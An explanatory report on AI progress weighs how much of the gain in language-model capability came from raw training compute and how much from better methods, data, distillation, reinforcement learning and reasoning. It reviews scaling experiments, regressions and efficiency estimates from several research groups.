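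Scale dependence probably matters more for estimates that go back to 2012 than for those that cover only recent models. In their 2025 estimate, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods raise the line relating capability to compute without making it steeper. In Gundlach's experiments, that assumption failed for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers but nearly held for later changes to the Transformer. Almost all the models in the 2025 estimate are Transformers, so the assumption is less of a problem there, unless mixture-of-experts designs or better data also change the slope.

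### How far the small runs can be trusted

The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the 6ND rule. Reaching the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means extending the fitted line by almost five orders of magnitude. If an LSTM needs some 1,300 times as much compute to match a 2017-style Transformer trained with that budget, it would use about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the LSTM line would have to extend around eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments.

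Over such distances, small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in each direction while holding fixed the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP. The estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponents without fixing the loss at that point, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more robust than the 3,360-fold estimate.

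The Transformer's slope is also uncertain at larger scales. The exponent of 0.093 is close to what another group found in similar experiments, but Hoffmann's much larger runs gave 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer.

Poor tuning could also distort the comparison. *Hyperparameters* are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the size of the adjustments to the parameters. The best settings change as models grow. Researchers have spent years working them out for Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. If the larger LSTMs had worse settings than the smaller ones, the LSTM's line would be too shallow and the gap would widen too fast.

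*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that the advantage of newer optimisers over AdamW, the standard one, shrank from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. But in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), the advantage stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers adjusted the settings carefully for each size. When they used a cruder rule for one of the new optimisers, its advantage at the largest size fell below 1.1 times. The shrinking advantage in the first paper could therefore be largely a result of how the optimisers were tuned.

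The evidence for the gap is better at scales up to about that of 2017. Gundlach's figure of 77 is close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues attributed to the Transformer, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) derived 20 to 50 from published translation results. Earlier research on speech also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. It is therefore reasonable to believe the gap widens with scale, but the multiplier at 2023 budgets is a guess within a range of at least two orders of magnitude.

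### Better data or better models

Gundlach's experiments used one dataset throughout, so they don't show how much of the gain came from data, which could be a lot. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that his best guess of a tenfold gain each year implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. He doubts that design changes could explain so much, because the two models aren't very different.

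Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data. In his experience, few changes to methods have had a massive effect. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and an extra stage of training on selected data after pretraining, and both depend heavily on their datasets. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes to more data and a closer match between the data and the skills that benchmarks test. To measure how much data contributes, he suggests training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

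Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind, described in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

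Because the training data differed, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, instead of by loss. They then calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or dataset needed to match the 2019 version at 10^19 FLOP:

| What changed | Gain from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
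| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

If the two gains were independent, the joint gain would be their product, 44 times, which is about three times the actual joint gain. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because adding a fixed number of points for each dataset and each recipe explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But improvements that nearly add up in benchmark points can overlap a great deal when converted to compute.

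The estimate for data also depends on what the benchmarks test. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. That material helps little with questions in ordinary English, but it would probably have helped more on a programming test. Patel and Han also expect the estimate for recipes to be less certain than their error margins suggest, because they had limited time to tune each recipe.

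Patel and Han warn that the balance could be different in large models, for two reasons:

- Many changes to model design make large runs possible in the first place. They stop training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that hardly arise at 10^19 FLOP.
- Careful filtering helps a small model use its limited capacity well. A large model has more room for mediocre text, and heavy filtering may leave so little data that the developer has to repeat it many times.

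Other research supports the point about filtering. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which concerns models of images and text, keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best in short training runs but worst in runs 20 times longer, because the model saw the same examples too often. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the stronger claim that, with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of 3, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

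The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 therefore applies to small models and easy tests. Frontier runs are more than a million times larger, and at that scale the gain from filtering may be smaller and the gain from recipes larger. On the other hand, the experiment leaves out data that experts write for developers and *synthetic* data, which other models generate. Ho notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on data and that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain that improvement, whereas a scale-dependent method needs larger runs to produce further gains.

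*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough breakdown for another small model, with a similar balance between data and methods. The recent open project Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with training that costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they are at least consistent with Patel and Han's results.

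### Distillation: using another model's compute

A distilled model, or *student*, can train on text its teacher generated or learn to copy the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the text alone because they also show which other tokens would have been reasonable.

A student can appear extremely efficient because researchers usually count only its own training compute. DistilBERT's 3% of its teacher's compute looks like a gain of more than thirty times, but someone had to train the teacher first. If the teacher took 1 unit of compute and each student takes 0.03, then the total for n students is 1 + 0.03n. Training n full-sized models instead would take n units, so the saving is

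n/(1 + 0.03n)

With one student, this comes to 0.97, which means no saving. With ten students it is 7.7, and it approaches 33 as the number of students grows. The calculation leaves out the compute the teacher uses to generate its output and treats the student as equal to the teacher, although DistilBERT performed slightly worse than its teacher.

Distillation therefore does save compute for someone who wants many copies of an existing capability. But in estimates of training efficiency, part of the gain comes from compute used in an earlier run, which the estimates don't count. This affects catch-up rates most, though frontier models may also benefit from distillation. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Some estimates meant to exclude distilled models still show fast progress, which suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation.

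### Does finding new methods take compute?

Efficiency gains could also depend on compute if researchers need large experiments to discover better methods. Sanderson and colleagues divide methods into compute-independent ones, which give similar gains at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm in small models but give large gains in big ones. Using published results, they estimated that, among the compute-dependent methods, the Transformer gave a gain of 20–50 times and mixture-of-experts models 7–11 times. The compute-independent methods they examined each gave a gain of less than 2 times.

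Researchers tested some of the methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient than the baseline.

| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some earlier ones) | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
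| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model writes) | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both independent methods plus FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention) | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as predicted, but never beat the baseline. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half at the larger size. If this trend is real, those methods also depend on scale, but they help less as models grow. However, two model sizes that differ by little more than a factor of two are too few to establish a trend, and all the models trained for only 50,000 steps, while a full run at the larger size takes about 600,000. The experiment does show that a researcher who tested sparse attention only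 on the smaller model would have had good reason to abandon it.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers used to develop successful methods. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible if regulators had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100 chips gave about the same result.

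The Transformer was one of the innovations that took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the original paper together used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. If Gundlach's extrapolation is roughly right, the Transformer's thousandfold advantage over the LSTM appears only in training runs hundreds of times larger than those experiments combined.

Developing new methods has taken more compute since then. Barnett found that the compute used to develop a new method grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 3.4. This estimate leaves out the quarter of innovations that needed almost no computation. The growth was faster than chips became cheaper but slower than the largest training runs grew.

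Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight, regardless of how much it improved efficiency. It also leaves out failed experiments, unpublished work at the leading companies and later tests at larger scales, so finding a useful method takes more compute than the count suggests. But researchers under a compute cap would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

The lack of large-scale tests may be the most important omission. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Choices that make little difference at small scale can also matter at large scale. Kaplan's error in dividing compute between model size and data did little harm in the runs of 2020, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is partly why it went uncorrected until 2022. The other likely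 reason is that finding the error required many expensive runs.

Forethought concludes more generally that growth in compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to discover. In a small experiment, a new method with a slight advantage can do worse than an older one that researchers have tuned for years. In a large experiment, the new method's advantage may be so great that even a poor implementation does better. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, a badly implemented one would still easily outperform an LSTM at current compute budgets.

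## Dividing capability gains between compute and efficiency

Raw training compute and training efficiency have both grown several-fold a year, so deciding which has contributed more means comparing their growth rates. Outsiders can estimate the growth of compute fairly directly. They usually infer the growth of efficiency from the progress that compute doesn't explain, so the comparison depends heavily on how they measure the effect of compute.

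### The circularity problem

GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher than GPT-4 on the capability index, which converts to about 500 times the effective compute. This factor is calculated from the capability scores, so using it to explain why GPT-5 is more capable would be circular. If GPT-5 had scored only 0.5 units higher than GPT-4, the conversion would have given about 20 times the effective compute, and that factor would have fitted the smaller gain just as well.

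Dividing the credit can be circular in the same way. If an analyst divides the 500 by the growth in raw compute and calls the rest efficiency, the two parts will always account for the whole gain. Overestimating GPT-5's raw compute tenfold would make its efficiency multiplier ten times too small, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

The claim becomes testable when researchers measure one of the quantities without using the scores they want to explain. There are two ways to do this:

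- **Measure the effect of compute.** Models from one family share a recipe and differ mainly in raw compute, so their scores show how much capability extra compute buys. Researchers can then calculate how much the growth in frontier compute should have added and compare that with the actual gain.
- **Measure the efficiency multiplier.** Researchers can take a multiplier from a controlled experiment, such as Gundlach's, and use it to predict the capability of models outside that experiment. If models with equal effective compute differed widely in capability, effective compute would be a poor explanation.

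Knowing how much compute affects capability is enough to divide the gains between compute and everything else. Testing whether effective compute determines capability requires measured efficiency multipliers, which outsiders can't obtain for a frontier model whose training methods are secret. The test also needs compute figures that are independent of the scores, so it can't use the ones Epoch derived from benchmark results.

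### From growth rates to shares

On a logarithmic scale, a simple formula gives the share of the growth in effective compute that comes from raw compute:

share of compute = ln(compute growth) / [ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency growth)]

The table uses compute growth of 4.5 times a year, the middle of Epoch's range.

| Efficiency growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Share of compute |
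|---|---|---|
| 1.13× | Whitfill's first-pass correction of the 2024 estimate | 92% |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 67% |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, rounded | 58% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate | 46% |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 | 40% |
| 60× | the highest catch-up estimate | 27% |

Compute and efficiency have equal shares when they grow at the same rate, so the dispute is about whether efficiency grows faster or slower than compute, which grows about 4.5 times a year. Uncertainty about compute growth affects the shares much less than uncertainty about efficiency growth. If efficiency triples each year, changing compute growth from 4 to 5 times a year raises compute's share only from 56% to 59%. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, compute's share falls from 68% to 28% across Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth, 2 to 50 times a year.

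Recent surveys of the evidence don't settle how much of the gains comes from compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives annual growth of about 5 times in compute for the largest models and 2 to 6 times in efficiency, which puts compute's share between 47% and 70%. The efficiency range appears to be the rounded interval from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of efficiency growth from 3 to 60 times a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, these estimates imply a share for compute between 27% and 58%.

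The formula also assumes that compute and efficiency affect capability only through their product. This assumption fails when efficiency gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the assumption and recommends estimating efficiency at several scales.

The share of growth in effective compute that comes from raw compute depends on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who scales up the same method every year. All the growth in the developer's effective compute comes from raw compute when measured against a dense Transformer, but only 74% does when measured against an LSTM.

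Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025 give a rough idea of how much credit could shift from efficiency to compute. If raw compute grew 4.1 times a year, its share of progress is 53% when the whole 21,400-fold gain counts as efficiency. Its share rises to 76% when only the 155-fold gain at a fixed 10^18 FLOP counts as efficiency and the rest is credited to compute. Both gains depend on the long extrapolations in Gundlach's work, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size.

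### Epoch's estimate of two-thirds

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from increases in scale. Earlier that year, Ho and colleagues had estimated that raw compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, while pretraining efficiency improved about 22,000-fold. From this comparison, they described compute's share as "slightly under two-thirds".

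The formula gives compute a 58% share for those numbers. The million-fold figure is rounded up generously, since compute that doubles every six months grows about 260,000-fold in nine years, which would lower the share to 56%. The paper's central estimate of 2.7-fold efficiency growth a year, combined with 4.5-fold compute growth, gives 60%. Two-thirds is therefore at the high end of what the paper's own estimates support, though compute contributes more than efficiency in each calculation.

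Ho and colleagues also divided the credit according to how much compute and efficiency each improved the models' predictions. The effect of one can depend on how much of the other is already there, so they used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every order of adding them. Suppose more compute alone would reduce the error by 6 points, better efficiency alone by 4, and both together by 8. Compute contributes 6 points if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 5. Efficiency contributes 4 points if first and 2 if second, so it gets 3.

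The table groups their results into scale (more parameters and data) and efficiency. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) are the older family of designs that includes the LSTM.

| Comparison | Scale | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 87% | 13% |

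"Algorithmic progress in language models" attributes 60–95% of the gains to scale and calls this weak support for the 2014–2023 calculation. Scale's share is larger here than in the calculation from average growth rates, probably because GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher were very large for their time. The comparison also has the weaknesses of the fitted formula, including Whitfill's objection, and leaves out post-training.

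### A regression on 809 models

The most detailed recent case for compute is the February 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and rescaled them so that guessing counts as zero. The 770 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, derive from 211 base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 809 independent pretraining runs.

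They fitted this equation:

ln[score/(1 − score)] = constant + slope × log10(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the *log-odds* of a correct answer, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, the developer term captures lasting differences between developers, and the remainder captures what is specific to one model. The developer term addresses part of Whitfill's objection because it allows some developers to be more efficient than others. It doesn't help if a developer saves its best methods for its largest runs or if its lead changes over time.

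The slope was 0.789, with a standard error of 0.192. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. To express any other effect as an efficiency multiplier M, Mertens and colleagues asked how much extra compute would have raised the log-odds by the same amount:

slope × log10(M) = effect, so M = 10^(effect/slope)

After accounting for compute and developer, models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first, October 2022 to September 2023. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are 1.6 years apart, so shared efficiency grew by about 3.5 times a year, close to other estimates. But the effect for the middle period was 0.702, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that period, which suggests that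 these estimates are noisy.

Differences between models were larger. The estimated efficiency multiplier relative to small developers was 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. Even after accounting for period and developer, the model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as the model at the 10th.

### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds.

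| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model-specific remainder | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

By this calculation, extra compute would have produced more than the whole gain by itself. The components add up to 2.6 because of rounding.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, in line with their headline result of 80–90%. These are shares of each model's *level* of performance, not of the improvement from one model to the other. Such shares depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is about 10^18 FLOP. A starting point of 10^22 FLOP would give 52% and 81% with the same data and regression. The change between two models doesn't depend on the starting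 point, so it is the better measure of what drove progress.

The split between compute and efficiency depends on the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues use 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP, far above the range of 1–6 × 10^26 that the hardware evidence supports. Each tenfold reduction in this estimate lowers the compute term by 0.79. The table repeats the calculation with lower estimates, and also with the slope of 0.467 that Mertens and colleagues found among larger models from major developers.

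| GPT-4.5's training compute | Multiple of Llama 2's | Compute term, slope 0.789 | Share of gain | Compute term, slope 0.467 | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 5,000× | +2.9 | 115% | +1.7 | 68% |
| 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 760× | +2.3 | 89% | +1.3 | 53% |
| 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 130× | +1.7 | 65% | +1.0 | 39% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 80× | +1.5 | 59% | +0.9 | 35% |

The last row uses Epoch's listed figure, which probably comes from benchmark scores, so that row's result is partly circular. Compute still accounts for most of the gain in every row with the main slope, but with the slope for larger models it accounts for about half or less unless GPT-4.5 used more compute than the hardware evidence suggests.

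Mertens and colleagues interpret GPT-4.5's remainder of −1.3 as a sign that it was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models. An overestimate of its compute would produce the same result. With a lower estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the remainder is close to zero.

### How well the result holds up

The lower slope comes from the 61 models above the median compute among major developers. The 61 below the median had a slope of 1.096. Additional compute may therefore raise capability less at the top of the range, but errors in the compute estimates could also lower the slope, and those errors are probably largest for large proprietary models. If the estimates for those models are generally too high, correcting them would steepen the slope and offset some of the reduction in the table.

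The slope also affects the efficiency estimate. Among the larger models, the effect for the last period was 0.799, so the shared efficiency gain was 10^(0.799/0.467), or about 51 times instead of 7.5. That is about 11 times a year, near Anson Ho's best guess. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only 61 models, but it shows that the case for compute depends strongly on pooling small and large models.

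Mertens and colleagues ran several checks:

- **A different benchmark.** On the hardest problems in MATH, compute explained 75% of the first frontier model's performance and 73% of the last one's. Shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute.
- **Different curves and dates.** Changing the shape of the S-curve, or replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth time trend, made little difference.
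- **A slope that changes over time.** The slope appeared to rise from 0.64 to 0.80, but the change was not statistically significant. The uncertainty is too large to rule out a real change, so this is weak evidence against scale-dependent progress.
- **No models with sizes from LifeArchitect.ai.** Without these 16 models, DeepSeek-V3 became the best recent one. Mertens and colleagues found that compute was still the largest contributor to the gain.

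The check without LifeArchitect.ai matters most because it removes the doubtful figure for GPT-4.5, but it also has problems. The table of results gives a total gain of 2.5, although the components add up to 1.2 and the two scores imply about 1.8. The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, seems to count all 671 billion parameters of a mixture-of-experts model that has only 37 billion active. For the active parameters, the 6ND rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With that figure and the same slope, the compute term falls from 1.5 to about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the gain. DeepSeek may be unusually efficient, so one model isn't conclusive, but this check doesn't support the conclusion that compute dominates.

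The sample also excludes reasoning models, because Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. They left out ten, including o1. Adding them made frontier progress less dependent on training compute, although training compute remained the largest factor. The exclusion removes much of the recent progress. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the capability frontier between October 2024 and their 2025 analysis was a reasoning model. On their index, o1 scores 2.28, while GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later, scores 2.09.

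Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency mattered much more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing about equally. This comparison holds capability fixed, so any fall in compute counts as an efficiency gain. Part of the saving may also be uncounted compute. The smallest model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, was pruned and distilled from a larger model, and its compute figure seems to leave out the larger model's training.

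### The case for efficiency

The capability index gives a more even division. Of the yearly rise of 0.55 units at the frontier, Ho and colleagues attributed 0.297 to better methods and data, using the average Llama slope. The other 0.253 units, or 46%, are left for compute. That is exactly what 4.5-fold yearly growth would add at this slope, since 0.168 × ln(4.5) ≈ 0.253. The agreement suggests that the compute data are consistent with Epoch's trend, but it doesn't confirm the slope, and the division changes with it:

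| How they estimated the slope | Slope k | Efficiency, units per year | Share left for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 27% |
| All models, with release dates | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 46% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 53% |
| All models, without release dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 62% |

Statistical error within the Llama families widens the range for efficiency to between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, so compute's share of the gains could be anywhere from 9% to 82%. The index's central estimate is a roughly even split, but the range is too wide to show whether compute or efficiency contributed more.

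Compute's share of the gains may also have fallen. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend in frontier capability to change speed once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. If compute had added 0.253 units a year throughout, its share would have fallen from 72% to 37%. The acceleration could be spurious, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But it is consistent with the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, and it would explain why estimates from data ending in 2023 give compute a larger share than estimates from later data do.

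Compute growth also seems to have slowed in the leading models. Epoch estimates that training compute increased less than threefold for most of them in the two and a half years after GPT-4, or by a factor of at most about 1.55 a year. At the Llama slope, that growth would add only 0.07 units a year, about a tenth of the faster rate of progress.

In a study of OpenAI's models, the share of progress attributed to compute will be much larger if the study ends at GPT-4.5 than if it continues to GPT-5. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 units higher than GPT-4 on the index. If it used 1–6 × 10^26 FLOP, compute could explain between about half and all of that gain. GPT-5 scored another 0.56 units higher but probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so compute in the final run would explain none of that gain.

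Anson Ho's remark in a 2026 post for Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. He wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If he is right about compute, it must have accounted for only a small share of that year's gains. However, he gives no figures for that year's compute, and developers rarely disclose how much they use for reinforcement learning, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency may come from compute that outsiders didn't count.

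*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software, with a range of 31–71%, and the rest to compute. The 46% comes from the 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the range corresponds to efficiency growth of about 2 to 40 times a year. The 2025 paper gives the same interval, so Tadepalli's analysis adds little new evidence.

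These shares don't directly predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. Mertens and colleagues expect that frontier progress could slow significantly. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the recent rate, if efficiency kept improving at the same pace without larger training runs. But if researchers need large experiments to find better methods, or if those methods save more compute at larger scales, a halt in compute growth would slow efficiency gains too, and capability growth would fall by more than compute's share.

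## Counting reinforcement learning and thinking time

Effective compute works best as a measure for models that answer immediately and get most of their ability from pretraining. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and their scores depend on reinforcement learning and inference compute as well as on pretraining. A user can often raise a finished model's score by letting it write more before it answers, so the same model can have several scores and therefore several values of effective compute.

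### How reinforcement learning spends its compute

Developers train reasoning models largely on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up for a model with 8 billion parameters. Each training step works roughly like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems. An answer can be up to 14,336 tokens long, including 12,288 tokens of thinking.
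2. A program gives each of the 768 answers a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each mark with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
4. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the text of the positive answers more likely and that of the negative answers less likely.

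If every answer reaches the length limit, one step covers 11 million tokens. Writing a token and training on it takes about 8N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, so the step takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. Pretraining on 11 million tokens would take 5 × 10^17 FLOP and give the model 11 million correct next tokens to learn from, while the reinforcement learning step gives it only 768 marks. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* likewise attributes the difference to the model having to write a whole chain of reasoning before it gets feedback on whether it was right.

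Some of those marks are useless. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, each mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. A developer needs a steady supply of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that the number of useful tasks was limiting the growth of reinforcement learning at the time. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation.)

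The first reasoning models used little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours of it, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

### Why thinking longer helps

If a model writes 10,000 tokens before answering instead of 100, it uses about 100 times as much compute on the question. It can refer back to what it has written, so it can use the extra text to try several approaches, check the results and discard the bad ones.

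In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to solve chess puzzles by first writing out possible continuations of the game. With reinforcement learning, the models considered more alternatives, proposed better moves and more often picked the best move on their list. But they didn't look further ahead, and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

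Reinforcement learning improves a model partly by teaching it to make better use of its thinking time. This makes it hard to say how much of a reasoning model's score comes from training and how much from inference.

### What reasoning was worth in o1 and Claude

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated an efficiency multiplier for reasoning models in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. They fitted an S-curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to pretraining compute. They then used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1's score, and divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

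The multiplier was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and on the order of 10 on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. Ho and Berg think that reasoning models like o1 used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so the extra training compute would explain very little of the gain.

They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added. The central estimate was again about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Users can turn off Claude 3.7's extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate its effect from that of the training. Each contributed a factor of roughly 3. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so part of the gain they credit to training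 may come from inference. Turning extended thinking on increases the model's output by another 10 to 20 times.

The capability index offers a rough check because it covers more benchmarks and its scores can be converted without knowing either model's compute. The table shows each difference in Ho and colleagues' scores as a multiple of effective compute, using three values of the slope k from Meta's Llama families.

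| Comparison | Difference in capability | Multiple at k = 0.20 | Multiple at k = 0.168 | Multiple at k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 (high) | 0.51 | 13× | 21× | 70× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking) | 0.25 | 3.5× | 4.4× | 8× |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (high) | 0.56 | 16× | 28× | 106× |

With the average slope of 0.168, the first two multiples are within a factor of about two of Ho and Berg's estimates. That is reasonable agreement for such uncertain figures, but both approaches may be biased. Ho and Berg note that better pretraining methods in later GPT models could make their multiplier too low. Epoch's published compute figure for GPT-4o is an estimate from benchmark scores.

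The gain also depends on the task. For Claude 3.7 with the largest thinking budget, the multiplier was four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, and it barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. They suspect reasoning helps most on tasks that are easy to check, because developers can train on them directly. Benchmarks contain many such tasks, so a factor of 10 is probably too high for work whose quality is hard to judge.

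### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5's lead of 0.56 units over GPT-4.5 is equivalent to using e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28, times as much effective compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If it used half as much, for example, its methods and data would have to be about 56 times as efficient.

Epoch illustrates how this could happen. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so a model might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

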